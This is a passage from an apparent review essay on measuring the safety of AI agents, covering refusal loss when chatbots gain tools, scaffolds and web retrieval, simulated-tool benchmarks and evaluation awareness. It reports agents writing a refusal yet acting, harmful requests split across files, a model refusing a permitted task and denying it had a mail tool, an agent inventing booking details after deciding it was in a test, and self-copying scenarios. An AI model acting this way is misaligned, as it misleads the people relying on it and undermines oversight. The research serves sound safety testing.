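Suppose employees approve 1,000 of the assistant's messages and notice nothing harmful. If they catch every harmful message, the same calculation as for 30 clean trials gives an upper limit of about 3/1000, or 0.3%, on the rate of harmful messages. At that rate, an assistant that sends 200 messages a day could still send three harmful ones in a working week.

The calculation changes if employees are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. When they catch only 13.6% of harmful messages, a clean record rules out only rates above

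3 / (1,000 × 0.136) ≈ 2.2%,

or about 22 harmful messages a week. Planted drafts are useful because they measure the catch rate, which the company otherwise has to guess.

Real use supplies more cases than tests usually can. If 500 employees each handle ten drafts a day, the company gets 5,000 new cases daily. But no record of practical length can rule out a disaster that happens once in a million messages. If an action could cause such a disaster, the company has to limit the agent's permission according to the possible harm, however good its record is.

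Whether someone can undo an action matters for the same reason, and the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about this when granting permissions. The company could make some of the assistant's actions reversible by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes or keeping deleted ones for a month. It can't recall a confidential price list once a customer has read it, so messages with such attachments should probably always need approval. Anthropic likewise still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, although its classifier did far better than the testers. A tired reviewer is a poor safeguard, but the company can ask for approval five times a day instead of 200 and give the job to someone with time to read each request.

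An agent's record also depends on the permissions it had at the time. Months of read-only use reveal little about how the assistant will send mail. Approved drafts are better evidence, but incomplete. When an employee corrects the second step of a plan, nobody learns what the assistant would have done at the third step without the correction. Attackers also have less reason to target an assistant that can't send anything out, and may start only when it can.

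To fill these gaps, the company has to test the wider permission before granting it. Anthropic did this with auto mode, which it first offered as an option and which outside testers attacked. In one exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that the classifier missed, and Anthropic's changes cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams but left it optional for large companies, whose administrators got more time to review the change.

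## Does a model's refusal of harmful requests survive the addition of tools and planning?

The easiest safety test for the office assistant comes at stage 1, when it is still a chatbot. The developers send the model a few hundred harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks a colleague into revealing a password, and count how many it refuses. If the refusal rate were the same at stage 6, they would need to measure it only once.

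A model that refuses harmful requests in chat may attempt them when given a browser. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, October 2024) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. Each task also has a chat version. For example, a user in chat might ask for an email that persuades someone to share their social security number, while in the browser version the agent has to write the email to a particular address. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent.

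Browser agents running on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted far fewer of the harmful tasks, 11% and 10% respectively. Sometimes an agent wrote "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" but then carried on with the task.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the models were losing track of the request in a long prompt. They put about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of a Wikipedia page before each chat request. Gemini 1.5 became somewhat more compliant, but the other models didn't, so prompt length alone can't explain the difference. The experiment didn't show which part of the scaffold was responsible. It changed the wording of the requests along with the scaffold, because a browser task needs details such as an address.

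### Adding a web agent's parts to a chatbot

To find the responsible parts, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, started with the bare model and added the parts of a web agent to it. There were three main additions:

- **The goal in the system prompt.** The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions. Many agents copy the user's request into it so that the model doesn't lose sight of the goal during a long task.
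- **Step-by-step action.** The model gets a list of possible browser actions and chooses one at a time.
- **The event stream.** The model sees a running record of its past actions and of the web pages it has visited.

Chiang and colleagues counted a response as a "clear refusal" only if the model declined and stopped. If it apologised and then acted, as some of the BrowserART agents did, they counted the response as a "soft denial".

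| Configuration | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| Bare model | 100% |
| + goal in the system prompt | 93.3% |
| + step-by-step action | 73.3% |
| + event stream (the complete web agent) | 53.3% |

The complete agent carried out the harmful task in a third of the trials. The model and the requests were the same throughout.

The effect of step-by-step action depended on where the goal was. Chiang and colleagues also tried a version in which the model planned all its actions at once:

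| | Goal in the user's message only | Goal in the system prompt too |
|---|---|---|
| No action instructions | 100% | 93.3% |
| All actions planned at once | 100% | 83.3% |
| One action at a time | 100% | 73.3% |

Step-by-step action changed nothing by itself but lowered the score by 20 points when the goal was in the system prompt, so the interaction contrast is 73.3 − 93.3 − 100 + 100 = −20 points. Testing step-by-step action only on the bare model would have missed this drop.

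People who distrust component tests would predict this result, but the experiment was very small. It used ten harmful requests, with three runs each, so every percentage in the tables comes from 30 trials. The 20-point drop, from 28 refusals to 22, is a difference of six trials, and two requests could account for all of them. Even if the 30 trials were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence for the total decline is stronger. The complete agent failed to refuse clearly in 14 trials, which must have involved at least five of the ten requests.

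The interaction may also be partly an artefact of using requests that were easy to refuse. If a model refuses every request, a slight weakening in its tendency to refuse can go undetected. With harder requests, of which the bare model refused perhaps 80%, step-by-step action might have visibly lowered the refusal rate even without the goal in the system prompt.

The order of additions matters here too. Chiang and colleagues never added the event stream to the bare model alone, so the 20 points attributed to it may come from its combination with other components. The event stream also made several changes at once, giving the model web pages to read, a history of its actions and the ability to act on a page. All the results come from a single version of GPT-4o from August 2024, tested on imitation websites. The use of imitation sites also affects the measurement, since clear refusals fell to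 10% on real sites.

A smaller result suggests that more refusals may not mean a safer agent. The agent normally has a model rephrase the user's goal before acting on it. When Chiang and colleagues turned this step off, clear refusals rose by 13.3 points, but the share of harmful tasks the agent completed stayed the same.

### The format of tool specifications

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, looked inside the model for the cause of the drop in refusals. They began with 400 harmful requests that involve tools. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, refused 58% of them in chat and 3% when they came with an agent's role description, tool instructions and tool specifications.

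A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Earlier research had found that refusal is associated with a particular direction in these numbers. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful requests, average those for harmless ones, and subtract. If r is the resulting direction and h is the model's activation on a new request, the refusal score is

s = (h · r) / |r|,

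which measures how far h points along r. Pan and colleagues then asked how well this score separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

They added the agent's text piece by piece, in three open models:

| Input | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
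|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| + role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| + instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| + tool specifications | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Specifications rewritten as plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Specifications with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Adding tool specifications caused the largest decline in every model. Pan and colleagues report an average decline of 0.136, but they measure it from the chat baseline, so it includes the effects of the earlier additions. The specifications themselves account for about 0.10 of it. As in BrowserART, a longer prompt without tools had much less effect.

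The last two rows show the effects of a tool specification's meaning and format separately. Tool specifications usually have a structured format with brackets, nested fields and a declared type for each input. Rewriting the same information as ordinary lines of text restored most of the lost separation, while keeping the structure but replacing the words with nonsense restored little or none. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use has taught models to associate this format with taking action, which seems plausible, though they didn't test this.

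To test whether the internal change affects behaviour, the researchers calculated the average shift that the structured format causes in Llama's activations, then subtracted it while the model was answering. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. Subtracting twice as much made the output unusable 77.5% of the time.

This led to a safeguard called SafeKeep. Before the agent acts, the same model reads the request alongside plain-text tool specifications and judges whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If not, the agent proceeds with the usual structured specifications. Average refusals of harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models. To see how much of this came from the format, Pan and colleagues also ran the judging step with the structured specifications:

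| Model | No safeguard | Judged with structured specifications | Judged with plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 6.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 36.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.6% | 66.4% | 57.4% |
| Average | 23.8% | 45.0% | 70.6% |

On average, the extra judging step added about 21 points and the plain-text format another 26. But the format's average benefit comes entirely from the two small open models. Plain text added 9 points with Gemini and took away 9 with GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini still handled more requests correctly overall with plain text (72.2% against 61.6%), because it refused fewer harmless ones. So format is a well-supported explanation for small open models, but it is unproven for the kind of model a company would probably buy.

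More generally, an edit that looks harmless can create a new configuration to test. If the office assistant's developers reformat the mail reader's specification without changing what the tool does, the earlier refusal results may no longer apply.

### What the agent reads

The assistant reads mail from stage 2 and web pages from stage 3, and this can weaken refusals even if nobody has hidden an instruction in them. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five models access first to Wikipedia and then to the open web. On one set of harmful requests, the refusal rates were:

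| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web | Open web + safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% |

The safety reminder told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and again before answering. It nearly restored the original rate in two of these models and had no effect on Mistral.

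When Yu and colleagues let Llama read one page from a single search, it refused noticeably fewer harmful requests. Letting it search four times and read ten pages each time lowered refusals only slightly more, and better search results didn't restore them.

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to the mere presence of retrieved text. Their main comparison can't establish this, because the agents also received a search tool and instructions to use it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, separated these possibilities. They collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and gave the same pages to eight open models in different ways. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request):

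| How the model got the page | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Page fetched in an earlier, harmless turn | 2.44 |
| Page fetched as part of the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Irrelevant page, fetched as part of the harmful request | 1.72 |

Most of the increase came from reading a relevant page, whether or not the model had used a tool to get it. Fetching the page as part of the harmful request added about 0.2 points more. Nawal and colleagues call this a commitment bias, because the model has already begun to carry out the request when it writes its answer.

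Even pages that argued against the request or warned about its dangers raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's page about evacuating a building. Much of the harmful detail in such answers wasn't on the page, so Nawal and colleagues suspect that the topic brings out knowledge the model already has.

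The results with irrelevant pages count against the format explanation. Those agents still had the tool and the instructions for using it, yet their answers were no more harmful than the bare model's. If tool specifications were enough to suppress refusal, their harmfulness scores should have risen anyway. The format explanation could still be compatible with these results, because the agents had a single simple tool and the prompt told them to base the answer on the page, which would be hard to do harmfully if the page was about something else. It is too early to say whether the format or the content of the pages is the main cause in general.

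The effect was much smaller in most of the commercial models. Pages that opposed the request raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, and those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. Fetching the page beforehand made DeepSeek-V3 more harmful, so a developer who chose that design because it reduced harm on average could make some agents more harmful.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

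In chat, a written refusal is the whole outcome, but an agent can write a refusal and still make the tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave seven open models a web address and a harmful task to carry out with the page. When a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time.

The tool in that experiment could only read a page, so calling it did no damage. For the office assistant at stage 6, the call sends the email. If the assistant refuses in its text but still makes the call, a test that checks only the text would record a refusal even though the email was sent.

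Counting only tool calls can mislead just as badly. Mistral-7B called the tool for 7.8% of the harmful requests, which looks safe, but it often answered without the tool and gave a harmful response to 67.2% of the requests. The other models called the tool far more often and gave far fewer harmful answers without it.

Nawal and colleagues also used a factorial experiment to measure how each part of a request affects whether the model calls the tool. They divided each of 147 requests into a topic, an action and a detail such as "step by step", and tested all eight combinations of keeping or neutralising each part. The action mattered most, changing the rate of tool calls by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. A refusal test that varies the topic but always asks the model to "explain" something may therefore reveal little about an agent that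 can also send, delete and buy.

Chat training can still make agents safer. When Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, unsafe tool calls also fell in three cases where the model kept using its tool for harmless requests, though some unsafe calls remained. We can reasonably expect a model that refuses well in chat to be a better starting point for an agent, but we can't infer the agent's refusal rate from the chat result.

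A planning agent can also receive a harmful request in pieces. *Structural Safety Generalisation in Agentic AI Setups* (2026) describes an experiment on five models that split harmful requests across several files and had sub-agents, helpers with their own context, read some of the files. Qwen3.6-Plus remained robust in all 11 conditions. DeepSeek V3.2 reached an average score of 0.591, where a higher score means a more successful attack, when sub-agents followed a trail of clues from file to file. Gemma 4 was more vulnerable with a single agent, and its scores with sub-agents were close to zero. A near-zero score might mean that the model recognised the harmful request or that it failed to put the pieces together. If it failed to put them together, a more capable version might be vulnerable.

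### Evidence that scaffolds change little on average

The largest experiment points the other way. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 responses from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- **ReAct**, the usual agent loop with written reasoning before each action. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
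- **A critic**, in which a second copy of the model reviews the first answer and the original model may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce**, in which the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers.

The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user's stated opinions) and whether the model refuses unsafe prompts without also refusing safe ones. The bare models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The averages conceal large differences between models:

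| Model | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All models | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

With map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers on the sycophancy questions fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The average across models changed by only 0.4 points, so it doesn't show these shifts.

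#### How the question format produced much of the fall

Three of the four sets of questions were multiple choice. Suppose a passage mentions a young man and an old man, and the question is which of them is forgetful. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct option is "can't be determined". Map-reduce might turn this into a smaller question about who seems more forgetful and pass it on without the options. The model then answers without seeing "can't be determined", and the final step has to choose an option based on that answer.

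Gringras checked the prompts at each stage and found answer options in 75 of 150 at the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 for the smaller questions. To test whether the missing options mattered, Gringras restored them for 200 of the bias and truthfulness questions. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. Across the five models in this test, the totals were 854, 681 and 784, so restoring the options reversed about 60% of the loss. Llama 4's safe answers did not recover at all. The restored version also told the model to consider the options, so some of the recovery may be due to that instruction rather than the format.

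Question format affects scores even without a scaffold. When Gringras asked matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, the open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones.

Removing the options lowered scores with map-reduce, even though open-ended questions score higher. The difference is probably that an open-ended answer can hedge, whereas map-reduce still has to end with one of the original options. A drop in a benchmark score after a company adds a planning procedure doesn't prove that the model has become more willing to do harm, because the procedure may have garbled the question.

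Scoring can also mislead in the other direction. An earlier version of the analysis detected refusals by searching for keywords, which would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings compared with using a model as judge.

#### How much this says about refusal

Gringras cautions that these benchmarks are proxies. They are distant proxies for refusal, since only 125 of the 2,617 questions in the full set (less than 5%) were unsafe prompts that a model should refuse. If a scaffold made a model refuse 40 percentage points fewer of these prompts and changed nothing else, the overall score would fall by about 1.9 points, which is within the 2-point margin.

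A model's score on the refusal benchmark can also rise while it refuses fewer unsafe prompts. The benchmark contains 375 safe prompts and 125 unsafe ones, and refusing a safe prompt counts as an error. A model that never refused anything would score 75%, slightly better than the bare models' average of 74.5%. Map-reduce raised the average score by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2, for instance, wrongly refused 37.1% of safe prompts, down from 57.1%, which is an improvement for users. But Llama 4's overall safety score rose even though its refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

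The scaffolds also differed greatly from BrowserART's. Their tools, a calculator and a scratchpad, could do little harm, and the ReAct agents used a tool in only about a quarter of their answers. The finding that two scaffolds had almost no average effect therefore doesn't contradict the browser experiments, but it undermines the broader claim that scaffolds generally make models less safe. It also makes the number of steps a less likely cause of any loss of safety. In a further experiment, Gringras kept four model calls per question and changed only their instructions. With minimal instructions, accuracy on the bias questions changed by less than 4 points in every model. With instructions to look hard for bias, it fell by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, mostly because the models started answering "can't be determined" when the passage gave the answer.

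### What would settle the disagreement

The experiments that found large declines in refusal used harmful requests and, in most cases, older or smaller models. The experiment that found small average effects used stronger models, but few harmful requests and no dangerous tools. The obvious test is to give current leading models the same harmful requests in chat and as agents with tools that could carry them out, but none of these experiments did this.

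Such a test would need to word each request identically in every configuration and pair it with a similar harmless request to detect needless refusals. It should record the written answer, the tool calls and the result separately. A factorial design could switch four things on and off: the goal in the system prompt, structured tool specifications, step-by-step action, and relevant retrieved text. This would give 16 configurations per model.

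The number of different requests matters more than the number of repeats. If the true refusal rates were those that Chiang and colleagues observed, the standard approximation gives

n = 7.84 × (0.933 × 0.067 + 0.733 × 0.267) / 0.20² ≈ 50

independent requests per configuration to detect the 20-point interaction between the goal and step-by-step action. Detecting a 5-point interaction with similar variation takes 16 times as many, or about 800. For all 16 configurations, that comes to roughly 13,000 trials per model, fewer than a quarter of the number that Gringras scored.

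The competing explanations predict different results. If the format of tool specifications is the main cause, rewriting them as plain text should restore refusals even when the agent has read nothing. If retrieved text is the main cause, refusals should continue until the agent reads a relevant page. If the leading models refuse about as often in every configuration, developers could reasonably treat the earlier declines as a weakness of older and smaller models. If refusals fall in some models and rise in others, as sycophancy did with map-reduce, no general correction to the chat result will work, and each company will have to measure its own agent's refusal rate.

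## What can an incomplete agent, or one with simulated tools, show?

A company that has to test its own agent will want to start before the agent is finished and before anyone connects it to a real mailbox. Both are sensible, but good results from either can mean very little. At stage 1, for example, the office assistant will pass every test for leaking confidential mail because it doesn't have access to any mail.

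### Agents that are safe because they can't do anything

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. It uses imitations of five office services (Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack) and has 44 tasks. Twenty test only whether the agent can do the job. The other 24 also give it a chance to do harm, such as by forwarding financial figures to an outsider. The researchers ran six models in four *harnesses*, ready-made programs such as Claude Code that run the agent's loop. All six models ran in the OpenClaw harness, so it offers the fairest comparison.

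The researchers could switch two additions on or off. One was a set of skills explaining the commands for each service, and the other was a coordinating prompt with ten rules. Five rules concerned safety, such as ignoring instructions found inside documents, and five concerned getting the job done, such as processing every item instead of just the first few. The experiment ran 7,224 trials across 33 conditions, with five attempts at each task per condition.

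Scores on the safety tasks run from −1 to 1. A harmful action makes the score negative and counts towards the unsafe action rate. Doing nothing earns 0, and finishing the job without harm earns up to 1. Li, Choe and colleagues also report a *safe completion rate*, the share of safety trials that score at least 0.8. In OpenClaw, the results were:

| Model | Unsafe, no additions | Safely completed, no additions | Unsafe, both additions | Safely completed, both additions |
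|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0% | 23% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 2% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 13% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 23% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 41% |
| GLM-5 | 0% | 1% | 23% | 48% |

The agents without additions took few unsafe actions, but their low rate of safe completions shows that they did little at all. Across the four harnesses, 39% to 65% of their runs ended within three steps. When asked to forward a project update, Opus replied that it couldn't send emails, although it had a tool for sending them. The additions only explained the existing tools, yet they raised the unsafe action rate from 0–4% to 7–23%.

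Safe completions also help when comparing finished agents. Flash-Lite and Opus have the same unsafe action rate, but Opus safely completed almost twice as many tasks. A rough way to combine the two measures is to look only at trials that ended in either harm or a safe completion:

unsafe share = unsafe / (unsafe + safely completed).

This gives 23 / (23 + 26) ≈ 47% for Flash-Lite, 32% for Opus and 15% for GPT-5.4. For Opus without additions it gives 0/0, which is undefined. That seems right, because those trials contain no evidence either way.

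When an agent declines to act, the safe completion rate doesn't distinguish helplessness from good judgement, so somebody has to read the transcripts to tell which it was. Without any additions, Opus refused to remove inactive members from a Slack channel because some of them might be on leave. The refusal was thoughtful, but it didn't count as a safe completion.

An early test can be informative if the agent can already act. Codex comes with built-in tool definitions, and GPT-5.4 completed 30% of the ordinary tasks there without additions, compared with 1% in OpenClaw. Its unsafe action rate in Codex was 10% with neither addition and 10% with both. In OpenClaw, the rate rose from 0% to 7%. These results cover only one model, but they suggest that engineers testing the office assistant should confirm it can complete a matching harmless task before they count a pass. For example, an assistant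 that doesn't forward the payroll may be unable to forward anything, so engineers should check that it can forward the lunch menu.

A failure at an early stage is usually more informative than a pass, because it shows that the model will take the harmful action in at least one configuration. But an incomplete agent can misbehave partly because it is incomplete. GPT-5.4 searched for service addresses, credentials or similar details in 80% of its Codex runs without additions, compared with 4% of its runs in OpenClaw. Some of the searching in Codex was for tools that nobody had explained to it.

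### What the skills and the prompt did separately

The researchers tested all four combinations of skills and prompt for only five of the 11 pairings of model and harness. For five others they tested only "neither" and "both", and for one they tested three combinations. The unsafe action rates in the complete sets were:

| Harness and model | Neither | Prompt only | Skills only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
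| OpenClaw, Flash-Lite | 0% | 17% | 18% | 23% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| OpenClaw, Sonnet | 0% | 15% | 9% | 13% |
| Gemini CLI, Flash-Lite | 0% | 13% | 48% | 33% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 1% | 15% | 21% | 13% |

Li, Choe and colleagues conclude that skills make unsafe actions more common and that the prompt counteracts the increase. They base this on interaction effects of −27.5 percentage points for Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI and −21.9 for Sonnet in Claude Code. The effects in the other three pairings were also negative, but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

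These figures don't measure how much the prompt protects against unsafe actions. On its own, the prompt raised unsafe actions in all five pairings, presumably because its rules about getting the job done got an idle agent working. If two additions each have this effect, their interaction will be negative even if neither makes the agent safer, because the second can't start an agent that is already working. Success on ordinary tasks shows the same pattern, with an interaction of −44 points for Sonnet in Claude Code.

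Adding the prompt to the skills gives a better measure of protection. Unsafe actions fell by 15 points in Gemini CLI and by 8 in Claude Code. In OpenClaw, they fell by 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but rose by 5 for Flash-Lite and by 4 for Sonnet. The fall in Gemini CLI is the most convincing because success on ordinary tasks also rose, from 26% to 41%. The rules may help less on other work, since the researchers wrote them after studying failures on mostly the same tasks.

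The order of additions could easily mislead a developer here, as it could with the guard that Choi and colleagues built. A developer who added the prompt first, with Sonnet in Claude Code, would see its safety rules raise the rate of unsafe actions from 1% to 15%, and might well discard the prompt.

One of the safety rules also caused harm. In one task, an email told the agent to check the legal department's rollout steps before changing any contracts. Sonnet noticed this instruction, dismissed it because it was inside an email, and changed all five contracts. A test of that rule using only malicious emails would have counted ignoring the instruction as a success.

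Testing one service at a time probably also gives too favourable a result. Agents had an unsafe action rate 10.4 points higher on tasks that involved several services than on single-service tasks, although they completed fewer of the multi-service tasks. Li, Choe and colleagues caution that their multi-service tasks may simply have been more complicated.

### How faithful are simulated tools?

The agents in ClawsBench used stubs instead of real services such as a mailbox. An agent reads every reply a stub gives, so small inaccuracies in those replies can matter.

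The easiest tool stub to build is another language model, which uses a description of the tool to make up plausible replies to the agent's calls. ToolEmu, an early safety test, works this way. According to Li, Fung and colleagues' review of 40 benchmarks, 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified held up as real-world risks. Nearly a third were therefore doubtful, and the figure doesn't account for failures that ToolEmu missed. A model may also simulate a tool inconsistently, for example by listing an email that the agent deleted three steps earlier.

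*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the simulating model itself. Each test case contains the state of an environment, an action, the resulting state and the reply. A program verifies the correct results, because using another model's predictions as the answers would make the check circular.

Li, Choe and colleagues instead wrote ordinary programs to imitate the real services. They recorded 169 exchanges with real accounts and used 328 automated tests to check that the imitations replied in the same form. They found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug, such as returning an empty field where the real service leaves the field out.

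Despite this care, the stubs could still be detected, because a command-line tool displayed a warning that authentication was disabled and that requests would not reach Google. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 refused 39 runs across 21 tasks because of this warning, but in Codex it saw the same warning and continued. GPT-5.4's unsafe action rate of 7%, the lowest in the OpenClaw comparison, is therefore partly a result of the simulation.

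A calendar tool's reply can also differ because the calendar already contains a meeting, even if the stub is correct. To account for the starting state, *MCP-Persona* (2026) took 50 real interaction records from Lark, a workplace app, reconstructed the state before each one, and gave it to the simulator. Half the records were of failed interactions. Including them was a good choice because a simulator built from documentation alone tended to return generic errors instead of the server's specific ones.

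Most simulated tools still work more smoothly than real ones. The ClawsBench services have no delays, no limits on the number of requests and no other users making changes at the same time. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) also says its simulator can't fully reproduce unreliable tools. This omission is serious for the office assistant because Yang and colleagues found that agents often turned to unnecessarily powerful tools when ordinary ones failed. A test with a mail server that never fails would miss that behaviour.

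Li, Fung and colleagues point out that OpenAgentSafety, which runs agents in more realistic environments, reports unsafe rates of 50% to 86%, while ToolEmu reports 23.9%. But the ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent it tested, and the two benchmarks use different tasks and models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from realism.

### Describing the situation instead of building it

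A written scenario is cheaper than any stub. The tester describes a situation and asks the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are a poor guide to what an agent built on that model will do. They identify four differences:

- A questionnaire gives the model a short summary with the important facts already picked out. An agent has to find them among everything else it reads.
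- The model chooses from a few answers, often supplied in advance, while an agent can combine many small actions that look harmless individually.
- A questionnaire usually ends after one reply, but an agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts.
- The scaffold changes how the model works through the problem by adding memory and prompting it to plan.

In their example, a model is told in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that situation would see a stream of office messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, and an email that mentions a new model version, with no indication that this was a moral test.

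Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support the argument with evidence that models change their answers when the wording changes in trivial ways. If a model gives different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer must wrongly predict what it would do. They also cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and that questionnaires may be valid for chatbots. They argue more firmly that anyone who uses a questionnaire to judge an agent should first show that the answers match its behaviour.

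Alt (2026) tested this fairly directly with robots in *SayDo*. In each of the eleven tasks, the instruction was harmless but the surroundings made it dangerous, such as putting a knife down when the only free space was a child's toy box. Each task had six versions, ranging from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm, and every version included the information that revealed the hazard. If the model declined, a simulated operator urged it up to three times to go ahead.

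| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| All six models | 14% | 47% |

The three closed models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable increase, and the two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every version. The questionnaire argument therefore held for three current models but, on these tasks, apparently not for the other three. The chat results didn't distinguish the two groups, since DeepSeek was as safe in chat as the GPT models.

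This comes close to the comparison missing from the research on refusals, although the instructions here were harmless. It also shows that adding realism doesn't always make the result worse. In a task that involved lighting a candle near a curtain, models acted unsafely in 57 of 60 trials when they answered from a picture, but in 30 of 60 when they controlled the simulated arm. Part of the difference between versions may come from the scoring, since a language model judged the written answers and software checked the simulator's state. Scoring seems unlikely to explain a rise from 2% to 80%, though, because the judge agreed with a person on 48 of 50 answers. The simulator is also only a stand-in for a real arm, so the results don't show what the models would do with one.

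### When the agent notices

An agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea saw this happen in a joint test, published in June 2026 as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues). The institutes gave three models 12 office and customer-service tasks with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own testing system and ran every task ten times with each model, for 720 runs.

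Agents rarely said they were in a simulation, and only did so in a flight-booking task, but those that did acted differently as a result. One agent, after its card was rejected, decided the site was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking site, reasoned that this was a test environment, made up reservation details and added the flights to the calendar. Neither run gives much evidence of how the agent would handle a real payment problem.

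The institutes could count only what the agents wrote down, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the wider evidence, which is mixed. When asked, leading models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. In some experiments, artificially changing a model's awareness of a test changed its safety behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another experiment, adding or removing explicit thoughts about being tested had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers.

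What an agent believes about a test can affect how it behaves. *Trilemma* (2026) separately labels reasoning that treats the people and company as fictional, reasoning that discusses how the simulation works, and reasoning that considers what somebody is measuring. An agent that thinks the customers are imaginary might be careless with their data, while one that thinks a grader is watching might be unusually careful. A company that groups these labels as "test awareness" could miss two errors that partly cancel out.

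More realistic staging can make an agent less likely to suspect a test. In early versions of SayDo, models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two routine tasks before it. The institutes hid local web addresses and file paths and adjusted dates to fit the story. These changes don't guarantee that the agent is fooled. Chiang and colleagues' web agent gave clear refusals to far fewer harmful requests on real websites than on imitations, though recognizing the imitations is only one possible reason.

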